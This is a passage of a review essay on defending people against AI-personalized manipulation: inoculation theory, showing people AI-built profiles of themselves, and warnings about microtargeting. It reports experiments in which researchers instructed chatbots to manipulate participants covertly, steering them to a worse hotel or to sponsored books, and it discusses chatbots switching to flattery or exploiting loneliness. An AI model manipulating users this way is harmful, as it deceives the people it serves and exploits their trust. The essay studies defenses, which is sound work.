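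That second result is hard to interpret. The adjustment uses the same untreated score for all three of a participant's treatments, so it cancels out when one treatment is compared with another for the same person. Something else must have changed the result, possibly the removal of outliers. In a further model that allowed for differences between people and between topics, no treatment had a reliable advantage over no treatment. The study also didn't test passive inoculation, because the essay participants read contained no misconceptions or refutations. Forty may be a promising way to deliver inoculation, and participants found it about as engaging as the alternatives, but the experiment doesn't establish that talking works better than reading.

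### Where the mechanism breaks

People who can identify emotional manipulation do not necessarily become better at judging what is true. *AI Watchdog* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok et al., 2026) cites five studies with 7,286 participants in which inoculation against emotional manipulation improved recognition of the technique. The inoculation improved people's ability to tell true from false only when researchers paired it with an accuracy prompt, a reminder to consider whether a claim is accurate.

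The likely reason is that true stories can be emotional too. One of the YouTube test headlines, with some words in capitals, described a sick old person who begged for help at a hospital and got terrible care after an enormous wait. A viewer could correctly identify the emotional language and still not know whether the story was true. If she rejects it for its tone, she may be rejecting a true report. The accuracy prompt directs her to consider whether the story is true, which the training had not taught her to do.

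Inoculation against inaccurate claims can also have narrow effects. *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* tested an accuracy-focused version. People who received it got slightly better at judging false statements that favored delaying climate action (by 0.11 standard deviations), but no better at judging true statements that favored delay, or statements, true or false, that supported action.

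Another weakness appears when nobody tells people to look for manipulation. In *Limited effectiveness of psychological inoculation against misinformation in a social media feed*, Wang, Phillips and colleagues (2025) tested the YouTube trial's video on emotional language in four experiments with 3,832 participants. People scrolled through part of a simulated feed, watched either that video or an unrelated one, and then continued scrolling. They could like and share posts as on a real platform.

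In two of the experiments, the feed contained real tweets, and the video made no meaningful difference to what people liked or shared. A third used invented posts that illustrated five manipulation techniques, and the video did not reduce sharing of the emotionally manipulative ones. The video reduced that sharing only in the fourth experiment, where all of the invented posts came from the set on emotional language. The effect was small (d = 0.16), and using only those posts effectively gave participants a hint about what to look for.

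The results with real tweets are weaker evidence against inoculation than those of the third experiment. Wang and colleagues measured how emotional each tweet was, and an emotional tweet about a family's good news is not manipulation, so viewers had no reason to avoid it. The posts in the third experiment were clear examples of the technique. In another simulation, reported in *Psychological inoculation protects against the social media infodemic*, 2,430 people in Britain saw real misinformation posts, and inoculation reduced their engagement with these posts more than warning tags did. Inoculation can therefore change behavior in a feed, but being able to name a technique doesn't reliably lead to that change.

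Poonsiriwong and colleagues ran the study closest to the situation this defense would have to handle. Their 150 participants planned a trip to Paris and researched a work presentation with a GPT-4o chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to manipulate them at ten set points. At one of these points, it warmly described a hotel that cost more and had lower ratings than the alternative. Before the conversation, some participants read definitions of five manipulative tactics, including flattery and bias toward a brand. Others read the definitions and wrote an example of a manipulative message.

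Participants who had no help followed 71.7% of the manipulative suggestions, and neither kind of preparation significantly lowered that rate. A warning during the conversation reduced it to 53.7%. Across all conditions, 80% of participants never flagged a manipulative message.

This is weak evidence against inoculation in general. With about 30 people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and the briefing defined the tactics without showing how to answer them. But it resembles a briefing that an employer or school might give. Participants also had the definitions fresh in mind, which real users would not, because protection fades unless it is renewed by something like the memory-focused boosters in *Psychological booster shots targeting memory increase long-term resistance against misinformation*.

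### What carries over to AI-personalized manipulation

The motivational half of McGuire's theory is the easiest to apply to AI-personalized manipulation. His students had never imagined an argument against brushing their teeth, so they had no reason to prepare for one. People who think nobody would tailor a scam to them are in the same position, and a demonstration gives them a reason to prepare.

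Refuting particular claims in advance is poorly suited to AI-personalized manipulation. A health agency can predict most of the arguments against a vaccine, but nobody can prepare a refutation of a message that a model will write next month about one person's debts. In McGuire's experiment, the closest parallel is an attack that used new objections. Refutation alone gave no immediate protection against it, but students who also had positive reasons for their belief did much better. By analogy, a person might more easily resist a hotel that a chatbot promotes if she had written down her budget and minimum rating before asking, although this stretches a finding about health beliefs a long way.

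Technique training looks more suitable because the techniques recur. A model can tailor its approach to a lonely person by using guilt or flattery, but people have long used both on each other. The difficulty is that a chatbot mixes these techniques with real help. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, the video stopped reducing sharing when the feed included other kinds of manipulation, and a long conversation about someone's marriage is more varied than that feed.

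A chatbot can also change its approach when the first attempt fails. If a user answers its argument well, it can drop the argument and start praising her judgment. McGuire's attacks, the YouTube headlines and the misinformation essays in Szabó and colleagues' study stayed the same however people reacted. Resisting them shows that people can withstand a first attempt, but they may still give in to a system that keeps trying new approaches. A companion chatbot is also more like a friend than an essay, and McGuire thought it risky to apply his findings to attacks by friends or by an authority figure in the room.

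In McGuire's experiment, a refutation after the attack protected beliefs about as well as one before it (12.31 compared with 12.16). Fact-checkers can provide a later refutation when a false story spreads in public, but not when only the target has seen the message. Resistance to private messages therefore depends more on what the target learned beforehand.

The accuracy prompt is also limited, because a manipulative message may contain no false claims. The chatbot in the Paris experiment could have steered people toward the worse hotel by describing its real strengths at length and saying little about the other. Asking whether each sentence was true would not have exposed this. Users would have needed to ask what the chatbot had left out and who would benefit from the booking.

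Komissarov, who wants to apply inoculation to ordinary AI assistants, sees a more basic difference in that McGuire protected beliefs people already held, whereas someone who asks an AI for advice often has no settled view yet. That person needs to learn when to accept an answer, when to check it and when to consult a human expert. Komissarov doubts that instruction alone can teach this, and argues that people have to experience an AI misleading them. McGuire's students, by contrast, didn't have to be fooled, because each objection in their refutational messages came with its answer. Komissarov's evidence that people need this experience is so far limited to informal observations from his own courses.

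## Showing people their own vulnerability and their own profile

People tend to think that others are easier to fool, so they can easily assume that a general lesson about manipulation is meant for somebody else. Psychologists call this the illusion of invulnerability, and people also have it about illness and infection. A woman who has it can agree with everything in a talk about tailored scams and go home planning to warn her father. The talk has not made her feel that her own defenses are weak, so by McGuire's reasoning she has little motive to strengthen them. A demonstration that uses her own data or her own mistakes is harder to dismiss as relevant only to other people.

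Some demonstrations show people that a message has just fooled them, and others show them that an AI system can work out facts about them. Experiments with advertisements suggest that people become more resistant after learning that they have been fooled. The evidence that seeing an AI-built profile of themselves has the same effect is much weaker, and people who see one often find it interesting or harmless.

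### Learning from having been fooled

*Dispelling the Illusion of Invulnerability* (Sagarin, Cialdini and colleagues, 2002) reports three experiments on ads that appeal to authority. The researchers taught students to distinguish fair appeals, which use a real expert on the product, from misleading ones, which use a model dressed as an expert. The students then judged ads of both kinds.

In the first experiment, the training made misleading ads less persuasive and honest ads more persuasive, so people became better at telling them apart, not just more suspicious.

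The second experiment tested whether the lesson would carry over to ordinary life. A few days after the training, the researchers showed the students ads it had not covered, this time outside the laboratory, and the students still resisted the misleading ones.

In the third experiment, Sagarin and colleagues compared telling people that they are vulnerable with proving it to them. Students in the proof group first rated a misleading ad. The researchers then directed them to their own answers and explained that if they had found the ad even somewhat convincing, it had fooled them. This produced the strongest resistance to misleading ads. The researchers concluded that training works best when people see both that a message is trying to manipulate them unfairly and that it could succeed. The delayed test was part of the second experiment, so it does not show how long the extra benefit of proving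 people's vulnerability to them lasts.

Coutinho and Sagarin (2007), in *Instilling Resistance to Scarcity Advertisement*, extended the idea to ads that falsely suggest a product is about to run out. They divided first-year psychology students into an untreated group and three trained groups. All three trained groups learned two rules for telling real scarcity from fake. One group also saw unmistakable evidence that misleading ads had fooled them. Another read that some advertisers fake scarcity. The third read this and rated how convincing they found a set of ads, but saw no proof that the ads had misled them.

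The students who had experienced being misled were substantially more resistant to fake scarcity afterward. The third group rated ads and learned the rules but did not become as resistant, so people also needed to find out that their own judgment had failed.

Both papers support Komissarov's view that people learn more from being misled than from instruction. McGuire's students didn't have to be fooled, perhaps because the objections they read were new to them. But people have seen thousands of ads, and many believe they have learned to see through them. Scams are probably more like ads, since most adults have deleted many unconvincing ones and may take this as proof that they can spot scams.

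Two features of these experiments will be difficult to reproduce with AI-personalized manipulation. The students learned a clear rule, because a man in an ad either is or is not an expert on the product. No equally simple rule distinguishes a chatbot that sincerely matches a user's interests from one that exploits the user's loneliness. The proof of each student's vulnerability was also unambiguous, because the researchers could point to a rating he had written down. Someone who looks at an AI-built profile of herself has not yet made a mistake that could serve as proof. She learns what a manipulator might know about her but has to imagine how it could be used.

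### Meeting one's own profile

The largest study to show people such profiles is *The Neighborhood*, named after its mock social network. Yu and colleagues at first told participants only that they would be trying an experimental platform. Participants created an account and spent at least five minutes posting, commenting, liking and following. Each participant was the only human user on the site, and a language model wrote everything the other "users" said, including replies to the participant's posts.

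The researchers then explained that an AI model could infer personal traits from this activity, and asked for permission to use one to do so. Of 262 participants, 218 agreed and received a report from GPT-4o about their age, gender, region and personality. The other 44, about one in six, declined. They may have been the people most worried about profiling. If so, the reactions to the reports came from a group less worried than average.

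GPT-4o correctly guessed the gender of 78% of participants and the age of 43%, judged by the details they had given the recruitment site. The figure for gender is well above chance, but the figure for age is less impressive. If GPT-4o chose among the five age ranges that the researchers had used in an earlier trial, guessing "27 to 45" for everyone would have been right about half the time. Participants rated its guesses about region as more accurate than those about age, but some had typed their region into their profile, so for them the model only had to read it. Participants who were more active on the site tended to give higher accuracy ratings, though the correlation was tiny (0.093).

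Afterward, 56.7% of participants said they expected to think more carefully about their actions online. Yu and colleagues asked everyone this question, including those who had declined the report, so the figure does not isolate the effect of seeing a profile. Participants had also just learned that the study was about AI and privacy, which made the responsible answer obvious. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell how many would have said the same after reading a paragraph about profiling. The researchers did not follow up to see whether participants had become more careful, though they suggest doing so.

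Most participants described themselves as very protective of their data, and only 2% said they were not protective at all. Many who called themselves protective received accurate reports. This is weak evidence of another illusion of invulnerability, because the study required participants to use the site for five minutes and so shows little about how well they guard their information elsewhere.

A better way to find out whether seeing a profile worries people is to ask how concerned they are before and after they see it. Farke, Balash and colleagues (2021) did this in *Are Privacy Dashboards Good for End Users?* with Google's My Activity page, which lists a user's past searches, videos and map use. The page is not an AI-built profile, since it shows raw records rather than inferences, but it is personal and often extensive. The 153 American participants explored their own page for two minutes,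 then looked at up to nine of their past activities, some of them 18 months old.

A third of participants reacted with surprise, and 35% said Google had collected more than they expected. Even so, 40% of participants were less concerned about Google's data collection by the end, while 45% were equally concerned and only 15% were more concerned. Perceived benefit rose for 29% and fell for 10%. A quarter said they would use Google's products differently in future, and people whose concern had risen were far more likely to say so.

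Some of this fall may have come from the procedure. Before giving their final rating, participants read Google's explanations of why it collects the data, and about two-thirds judged them at least slightly appropriate. Farke and colleagues acknowledge that without a control group they cannot rule out causes other than the page itself. Even so, the result suggests that seeing one's own data is not always alarming. Because surprise and concern moved in opposite directions, an audience's surprise is poor evidence that a demonstration has made people feel threatened.

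### When the profile fascinates

People can also be curious about a profile the way they are about a personality quiz. *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?* (Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues, 2026) presents the Reflective Layer, a tool that shows people what a language model can infer from their own ChatGPT history. It first extracts facts from the person's messages, such as that they asked for help with a sick-leave email. It then combines related facts into inferences about identity, personality, interests, habits, relationships and goals. Each inference comes with a confidence score, an estimate of how sensitive it is and links to the messages behind it.

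Eighteen regular ChatGPT users explored their profiles for about 15 minutes. Each then chose one inference from each of six categories, and the tool added the most sensitive of those remaining in each category. This gave 215 rated inferences rather than 216, because one participant had one too few. The selection deliberately included the inferences most likely to disturb people.

Participants were mostly intrigued. On scales from 1 to 5, their interest averaged 4.33, while fear averaged 1.72 and feeling upset averaged 1.67. Their comfort with the inferences averaged 4.0. One participant compared the tool to a journal because it revealed patterns he would not have noticed by rereading his chats. Yet 14 of the 18 were uncomfortable with at least one inference, and the averages don't reflect those moments, which might have created a sense of threat.

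These moments came mainly when an inference was both intrusive and unexpected:

| Type of inference | Number | Average comfort (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither intrusive nor surprising | 82 | 4.82 |
| Intrusive but not surprising | 12 | 3.17 |
| Both intrusive and surprising | 23 | 1.74 |

The remaining inferences fell between these groups. When an inference was both intrusive and surprising, participants objected less to its content than to how the system could have made it. One woman was startled that the system had inferred she might be socially isolated, although she did not dispute it. A manipulator could exploit that kind of fact, and a demonstration that listed her hobbies would not have had the same effect.

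Comfort also depended on who would use the information. Participants were fairly comfortable with the AI company using its inferences about them to improve conversations (3.75), but much less comfortable with advertisers using the same inferences (2.58) or outside apps acting on them (2.34). A profile may seem harmless until people picture someone else holding it. Monteiro and colleagues did not ask about anyone as hostile as a scammer. Their results suggest showing people what a particular sender could write to them using their profile, although nobody in the study received such a message.

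The volunteers were also unusual. Fifteen of the 18 used a language model every day, and all were willing to upload their chat history to a research tool. People who avoid chatbots out of distrust would probably be less delighted, but they may also need the warning less.

In *Value Faces*, Koo, Rashed and Jahanbakhsh (2026) found similar curiosity when they built profiles from private messages. They used a language model to rate how strongly a person expressed each of ten basic values, such as achievement, security or tradition, in conversations with different friends, relatives and colleagues. Eighteen participants, mostly students, supplied 79 chat histories and used the results to understand themselves. One noticed how much freedom her boss gave her, and another thought she might check future messages to her parents for needless apologies.

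The system was designed for self-reflection, so this is a success for *Value Faces*. But it also shows how much people can enjoy an hour with a machine's account of their private lives. The account can also change their minds about themselves. One participant found that some of his profiles were the opposite of what he had said about himself in a questionnaire. After reading the model's explanations beside his old messages, he decided he could not dispute its reasoning. He may well have been right to reconsider, since he had the evidence in front of him. But a manipulator could exploit the same openness by giving someone a flattering or discouraging account of herself, backed by a few real quotations.

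### When the profile is wrong

A wrong guess can reassure people that they are hard to read. In *The Neighborhood*, some participants said they had expected the errors, in a few cases because they had put false information in their profiles. Several were pleased that GPT-4o underestimated their age. These people could reasonably leave the study more confident in their privacy than before.

This confidence would be misplaced. GPT-4o had only a few minutes of activity on an unfamiliar site to work with, whereas a real manipulator might have years of posts or chats and a much better model. A manipulator may also need only one correct guess, so the percentage of correct guesses is a poor measure of the danger, even though it is the natural result to display at the end of a demonstration.

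Errors do not always reassure people, however. Participants judged 22 of the Reflective Layer's 215 inferences to be inaccurate and uncomfortable, compared with 15 that were accurate and uncomfortable. The tool attached someone else's name to one participant and treated details from a pasted job description as facts about another. It also inferred a habit from one woman's single request. People do not mind a wrong age, but they do mind errors that touch their identity or character.

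This discomfort still does not prepare people to resist manipulation. Participants who disliked an error often wanted to correct it, and one wished she could tell the system it was wrong. That would be sensible with an assistant she trusts, but it would give a manipulative chatbot a reliable fact in place of a bad guess. Scammers and interrogators have long made false statements to get people to correct them, so a good demonstration would need to warn people about this urge instead of encouraging it.

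An organizer might respond by showing only the correct guesses. That would make the session more dramatic, but it would lead people to overestimate what AI systems know about them. Showing the errors and explaining why they offer little protection is more honest. We don't know whether audiences remember the explanation or only the errors.

### When the profile is vague

People can also learn nothing from a correct profile. In a second study, *How Does Connecting Online Activities to Advertising Inferences Impact Privacy Perceptions?*, Farke, Balash and colleagues (2023) tested whether people would worry more if they understood what Google does with their records. They asked 170 participants to play the part of Google's advertising system. Each participant looked at up to nine of their own searches, videos and map activities and labeled each one with the interests they thought Google would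 infer.

Overall, concern changed little after this exercise. It rose for 29 people, fell for 27 and stayed the same for 114. The 133 participants who had ad personalization turned on then saw the interests Google had actually assigned to them. Their concern fell moderately (an effect size of about 0.4, where 0.3 counts as medium), even though most found the list at least somewhat accurate.

Many participants were relieved when they compared their own labels with the interests Google displayed, which they said were too generic to worry about. They had often labeled their activities specifically, writing "Minecraft" or the name of a Taylor Swift album, while Google's labels were closer to "sports." Only about a quarter of the labels that participants chose appeared on their Google list.

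Farke and colleagues call this the generic paradox, because people judge each label separately and overlook how much the labels reveal together. Participants had a median of 180 interests each. Suppose that each of ten labels applies to one person in five, and that the labels are unrelated to each other. Then only about one person in ten million has all ten:

(1/5)¹⁰ = 1/9,765,625

Real interests overlap, since people who like hiking also tend to like camping, so ten real labels would rule out fewer people than this. But a list of ordinary facts can still describe very few people. The researchers suggest that dashboards should show users how generic labels become specific when combined.

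The displayed list may also have confirmed what people already believed. In interviews by Warshaw and colleagues, cited by Farke and colleagues, few people thought companies could make deep personal inferences. Most assumed that companies relied on basic demographic facts or simple interpretations of what people did online. Someone who believes this and sees "sports" and "travel" in her ad settings has no reason to change her mind.

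In the Barnum effect, people don't notice that a description of them is vague enough to fit almost anyone, and they accept it as a precise account of themselves. The psychologist Bertram Forer showed this in *The Fallacy of Personal Validation* (1949). He gave 39 students the same personality sketch, which each student thought was written for them individually. On average, they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

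Language models can easily write this kind of text. Monteiro and colleagues illustrate their tool with a woman who asks for help with a sick-leave email. The tool infers that she "may feel work pressure while sick," which is true of most people with a job. Their participants judged 77% of the inferences accurate, but this figure includes both real insights and statements that nearly everyone would accept. *The Neighborhood* has the same problem with personality, where participants' own ratings were the only check.

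Researchers could separate the two by showing each person her own profile and a stranger's without telling her which is which. If she rated her own at 77% and the stranger's at 60%, only the 17-point difference would reflect something the model had learned about her. None of the profile studies reviewed here made this comparison.

*Value Faces* comes closest to ruling out the Barnum effect. Koo and colleagues asked participants to compare their relationships before seeing any results, so a profile could not have swayed their answers. One question, for example, was whether they showed more concern for achievement with an adviser than with friends. Excluding neutral answers, participants agreed with the system about the direction of the difference 71% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The researchers asked only about differences the system rated as large, so it may be less accurate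 about subtle ones. A separate test also suggested modest but real accuracy. Using only the value ratings, a program matched new conversations to the right relationship 37% of the time, compared with 23% by guessing.

In a demonstration, the Barnum effect creates a false sense of threat, because someone impressed by a vague profile may come to believe that AI systems can read her mind. The generic paradox prevents a justified sense of threat, because someone who sees through the profile may conclude that these systems know nothing useful. It would be better to show both people one specific inference and the messages that led to it, which the Reflective Layer and *Value Faces* can do. In *Value Faces*, seeing the messages also helped people reject the model's mistakes. One participant opened a conversation with his mother and found that the model had taken a joke literally.

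Some personal displays do seem to prompt action. Farke and colleagues describe a field study by Weinshel and colleagues, who gave people a browser extension that visualized what online trackers could infer from their browsing. Those who saw examples understood tracking more accurately and were more likely to take action to protect themselves from it. The results may differ from those for Google's page because the extension followed people's real browsing over time, while Google's page presented a finished list of interests. However, people can block trackers without getting better at resisting manipulative messages.

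### Public demonstrations

Organizations are already using demonstrations without waiting for better evidence. CivAI reports giving more than 100 briefings to public bodies and civil society groups on subjects including deepfakes, elections and fraud against older people. CivAI's *Demos of AI-Powered Cybersecurity Threats* sums up the reasoning behind its method in the heading "Seeing Is Believing." CivAI keeps its stronger demonstrations private to prevent misuse.

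The session that Krietzberg described in the Hermiston Herald was one of these. Besides the phishing email, it included cloned voices and fake images, and he was the target throughout. The National Cybersecurity Alliance, an American nonprofit that promotes online safety, has used the public phishing tool, whose targets are famous or fictional, in an awareness campaign. Visitors can reply to the simulated email or click its link to see where it leads.

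Limiting the tool to public figures is a reasonable precaution, since anyone could otherwise use it to prepare a real attack on a neighbor. But it removes the feature that mattered most in the advertising experiments. Watching an AI system plan an attack on a famous athlete shows visitors that such attacks are possible, but they may still think that only famous people are targets. Another public CivAI demonstration avoids this problem by letting people make a deepfake of themselves in five seconds. It shows them that a criminal could impersonate them, but it doesn't show that they could be fooled themselves.

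In one respect, CivAI's phishing tool is better suited to creating a sense of threat than the profiles in the research studies. Google's list contains interests and *Value Faces* shows values, but the phishing tool turns its profile into a plan of attack, so the audience sees how an attacker could use the facts. Monteiro and colleagues' participants became less comfortable as soon as they considered other people using their information, which suggests that showing this use matters.

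CivAI reports how many briefings it has given, but not what audiences did afterward. Officials may need something different from a briefing than members of the public do. A legislator who leaves with a vivid sense of what AI systems can do may write a better law even if she is as easy to phish as before, so testing whether attendees can resist manipulation would not measure everything CivAI hopes to achieve.

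### The missing test

The studies reviewed here that showed people a profile of themselves did not test whether those people could then resist manipulation. Yu and colleagues measured expectations, Monteiro and colleagues measured feelings and preferences, and Farke and colleagues measured concern and plans. Participants who felt alarmed might still have been fooled by a tailored message, and those who felt no concern might have recognized one more easily a week later because they knew what such messages draw on. An exercise in which people reflect on their own personality before judging targeted ads is closer to such a test, but it does not show them a profile that an AI system has built from their data.

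The best argument for profile demonstrations is therefore a loose analogy with the advertising experiments. Sagarin's students learned that they had made a mistake and got a rule for avoiding it next time. Participants in *The Neighborhood* learned that a model could guess their age and gender, and got some information about how social media companies make similar guesses. They did not practice distinguishing honest personalization from manipulation.

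A closer equivalent would let an AI system influence people first and then explain how it did so. Poonsiriwong and colleagues' experiment with the Paris trip already had most of what this requires, because the researchers recorded each manipulative suggestion that participants followed. They could have shown each person the hotel she picked, the better one she passed over, and the description that changed her mind, which would be the kind of proof Sagarin's students received. Adding her AI-built profile could then show how the chatbot might have tailored the description to her. Comparing this group with people who saw only the profile, or only the mistake, would show whether the profile adds anything.

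Such a demonstration has to deceive people before it can teach them. *The Neighborhood* offers one way to handle this. Participants agreed to a study without knowing its full purpose, and the researchers asked for consent again before using their data to profile them. The stakes would have to stay low, so a demonstration could stage a hotel booking but not a message about someone's dead husband, even though the message is closer to what a real manipulator might send.

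The method also depends on fooling people. Sagarin's proof applied only to students who had found the misleading ad at least somewhat convincing. People who see through a staged attempt learn that they were right to trust their judgment, and may become less careful. Simulated phishing, which many employers use on their staff, has the same weakness. If the tailored emails at the German university had been the demonstration, nine out of ten recipients would have had no mistake to learn from.

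## Recognizing a tailored message and resisting it

Someone who realizes that an ad is tailored to her may still want what it offers. Researchers have mostly studied recognition and resistance separately. Some taught people to spot ads that fit their personality, while others warned people about such ads and measured how persuasive the ads remained. People learn to spot tailored ads fairly easily. Warnings have done much less to weaken the ads' appeal, although the best-known negative result is less conclusive than it looks.

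### Spotting an ad aimed at oneself

The exercise in which people reflect on their own personality comes from *Boosting people's ability to detect microtargeted advertising* (Lorenz-Spreen, Geers and colleagues, 2021). In two online experiments, 828 British women judged whether each of ten ads for beauty products targeted their own personality. Five ads had slogans for extraverts, such as "Love the spotlight," and five had slogans for introverts, such as "Beauty isn't always about being on show." An extravert scored a point by saying that an ad for extraverts targeted her or that an ad for introverts didn't, so guessing would give a score of about 50%.

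In the first experiment, one group answered eight questions about how extraverted they were, then spent at least a minute looking at feedback that ranked them against 100 people of similar age. The comparison group did the same for an unrelated trait, affinity for technology. In the second experiment, nobody got feedback until after judging the ads, and some women only read a description of a trait.

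| Before judging the ads | Extraversion | Unrelated trait |
|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire and feedback (first experiment) | 90% | 64% |
| Questionnaire without feedback (second experiment) | 83% | 67% |
| Description only (second experiment) | 72% | 70% |

The description did not help, even though it named the trait the ads used. Answering questions about themselves raised women's accuracy by about 15 percentage points, and the version with feedback raised it by 26. The gain also appeared in a measure that separates discernment from response bias, so the women had not simply become more inclined to say that an ad was aimed at them.

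The effect of the feedback is harder to determine. Lorenz-Spreen and colleagues used each woman's questionnaire score to classify her as an extravert or an introvert, then marked her test answers against that classification. Women in the feedback group had read "You are extraverted" (or introverted) just before the test, so they had been told the classification that determined every correct answer. The questionnaire alone made no difference for moderately extraverted women, perhaps because they did not think of themselves as extraverts until the researchers told them. Some of the 26-point gain may therefore come from the women in the feedback group knowing how they had been classified. The 15-point gain is a safer estimate of how much the exercise improved the skill.

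A demonstration that gives people a finished profile is like giving them the feedback without the questionnaire, which neither experiment tested. The description failed and the questionnaire worked, which suggests that naming a trait is not enough and that people should think about themselves first. Before revealing the profile, a presenter could ask each person to write down what an AI system might infer about them and which of those facts a manipulator would use.

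Even then, real messages would be harder to recognize than the beauty ads. The researchers told the women that the ads targeted different personalities, and the women had to consider only one trait. They also saw ads for the opposite personality, which made the contrast obvious. A lonely man who gets a warm message from a chatbot doesn't see the version it would have written for someone with many friends, and nobody tells him that loneliness is the trait to think about.

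The experiments also did not measure whether the ads became less appealing. An extravert might recognize that a lipstick ad saying "Love the spotlight" is aimed at her and still buy the lipstick.

### Warning people about a tailored ad

Carrella, Simchon and colleagues (2025), in *Warning people that they are being microtargeted fails to eliminate persuasive advantage*, measured the appeal directly. They used a language model to score how well the text of real political ads, which had run on Facebook in Britain, suited people high or low in openness to experience. Participants, all from the top or bottom 30% on that trait, each rated 15 ads on a five-point scale. Ten ads matched the person's openness and five did not. Five of the matching ads, chosen at random, came with a popup that the reader had to close. In the last two studies, the popup described the ad as "written in a style tailored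 to appeal to you" and gave psychological microtargeting as the likely reason.

| | Study 1 (666 people) | Study 2a (432) | Study 2b (669) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, untargeted ads | 2.47 | 2.59 | 2.65 |
| Average rating, targeted ads with warning | 2.66 | 2.71 | 2.76 |
| Average rating, targeted ads without warning | 2.68 | 2.74 | 2.84 |
| Advantage of targeting | 0.215 | 0.149 | 0.171 |
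| Reduction from the warning | 0.026 | 0.033 | 0.063 |
| Share of the advantage removed | 12% | 22% | 37% |

Targeted ads did better in every study. The warning lowered their ratings slightly each time, but the reduction was statistically significant only in Study 2b, and only narrowly. The advantages and reductions come from the researchers' statistical model, so they differ slightly from the gaps between the averages.

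Carrella and colleagues concluded that the warning had no meaningful effect, including in Study 2b. They used an equivalence test, in which researchers set a band around zero that covers effects too small to matter. If the plausible range for the measured effect lies entirely inside the band, they treat the effect as practically zero. The band here was ±0.126, and the ranges for all three results fell inside it.

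That band is too wide for this question because it is a default setting, equal to a tenth of the standard deviation of the ratings, and is not based on the size of the advantage the warning was supposed to remove. That advantage was only 0.149 to 0.215, so a warning that truly removed 0.126 would eliminate between 59% and 85% of it and still count as practically zero. The plausible ranges were somewhat narrower than the band, but they still allow for a warning that removed 40% of the advantage in Study 1 and about two-thirds in the other two studies.

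The studies' high statistical power has the same limitation. The researchers calculated it for a warning that made targeted ads 5% less persuasive, or about 0.14 points. To reduce persuasiveness by that much in Study 2a, a warning would have had to remove more than 90% of the targeted ads' advantage.

A rough pooling of the three studies suggests that warnings reduce the advantage by about 0.04 points, or a quarter of its average size, with a plausible range from almost nothing to about 0.08. The paper's title is right that warnings fail to eliminate the advantage, but they may well reduce it. The reduction matters little to an individual reader, since the whole advantage is only about a fifth of a point on a five-point scale.

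The design may also have hidden part of the warnings' effect. Everyone read about microtargeting, either in the instructions or in the popups, and learned that only some targeted ads would carry a warning, so a cautious reader had reason to suspect the unmarked ads too. The studies therefore measured what a popup adds for people who already know about targeting. A pilot with 565 people included a separate group that saw no warnings, but it had only about a one-in-four chance of detecting the effect the researchers were looking for.

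Finally, the ratings were self-reports. The scale included statements about liking an ad and being willing to click on its link, but nobody had to click, donate or vote. A reader might agree that an ad was persuasive for people like her and still decide to ignore it because of the warning. Carrella and colleagues acknowledge that popups might reduce clicking or sharing even if they leave ratings unchanged.

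### What the warning reveals

The popup told people that an ad suited them, but not that anyone had done something objectionable. Kim, Barasz and John (2019), in *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, examined how people react when an ad comes with an explanation of how the advertiser used their data. They argue that people expect information sharing online to follow the same norms as it does offline. Someone may not mind a shop remembering what she bought there, but object if it learned about her purchases from another company.

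Disclosure hurt ads that broke these expectations. According to RetailWire's *Will greater transparency drive a digital targeting backlash?*, people responded about 24% less favorably when they learned that an ad used their clicks on a third-party website. Disclosing an acceptable use of data could help the advertiser. In two field studies described in Boston University's *Can online ad transparency enhance ad effectiveness?*, it made customers of loyalty programs they trusted more likely to click on recommended products.

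This may help explain why Carrella's popup had so little effect. Participants knew that the personality information came from surveys they had answered on the same platform, which most people would probably find acceptable. An AI-built profile consists of inferences that the person never agreed to, so a demonstration of how a system made those inferences might produce more resistance.

However, people who resist for this reason are judging how the sender got the information, which is a poor guide to whether the message is honest. A useful health reminder based on an inferred illness would lose credibility, while a scam built from facts the victim had posted publicly might not. Manipulators also don't disclose their use of personal data, so targets would have to suspect it on their own.

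Another common proposal is to label AI-written text. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in favor of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers attributed the message to an expert AI model, to a human policy expert or to nobody. On average, the messages moved support by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Of the people who saw the AI label, 94.6% believed it, but the labeled group's opinions changed about as much as those of people who saw no label. The margin of error rules out a difference of more than about 2 points, or a fifth of the total effect.

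These messages were open arguments with the factual errors removed, so readers had little reason to discount them because of who wrote them. Calling the model an "expert" may also have added some authority. Other studies have found that people are less persuaded by messages they are told an AI wrote. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes a controlled experiment in which people judged arguments significantly less persuasive when they were labeled as coming from an AI system instead of a human. But it also reports that the label made minimal difference when messages matched the reader's personality. If that holds more widely, authorship labels would be least effective against the messages that this defense is meant to counter.

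A warning can have a larger effect when it gives people a reason to think the source is working against them. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked with ChatGPT about an economic misconception they held, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read a warning that the model's training data favored the political party they opposed. The strongest version of the warning also described the political donations and statements of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and included a photograph of him with a politician from that party.

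The conversation reduced agreement with the misconception by 1.20 points on a five-point scale among people who had seen no warning, and by 0.86 points among those who had seen the strongest one. The warning removed 28% of the effect (plausible range 16% to 40%). A general notice that AI systems can be biased reduced the effect significantly less than the partisan warnings did. In the transcripts, people who had seen the strongest warning wrote more and argued back more, which is the response McGuire hoped a warning would produce.

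In this case, though, the chatbot had been instructed to be truthful and was telling people what most economists believe, so the warning made people more resistant to accurate information. A demonstration that presents AI systems as opponents could have the same effect.

### When people know and go along anyway

A warning may affect people's ratings and opinions differently from their choices. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) had 2,012 regular e-book readers choose a book to receive from a large catalog. The researchers secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people who used a search page that placed sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, about the rate expected by chance. Among people who talked with a chatbot instructed to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% did.

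Another group used the same persuasive chatbot, but the researchers warned them beforehand that it would promote some books and labeled those books "Sponsored." In this group, 55.5% chose a sponsored book, 5.7 points fewer than in the group without the warning and labels. The difference was not statistically significant. Even if the true effect were twice as large, the chatbot would have kept most of its advantage over the search page.

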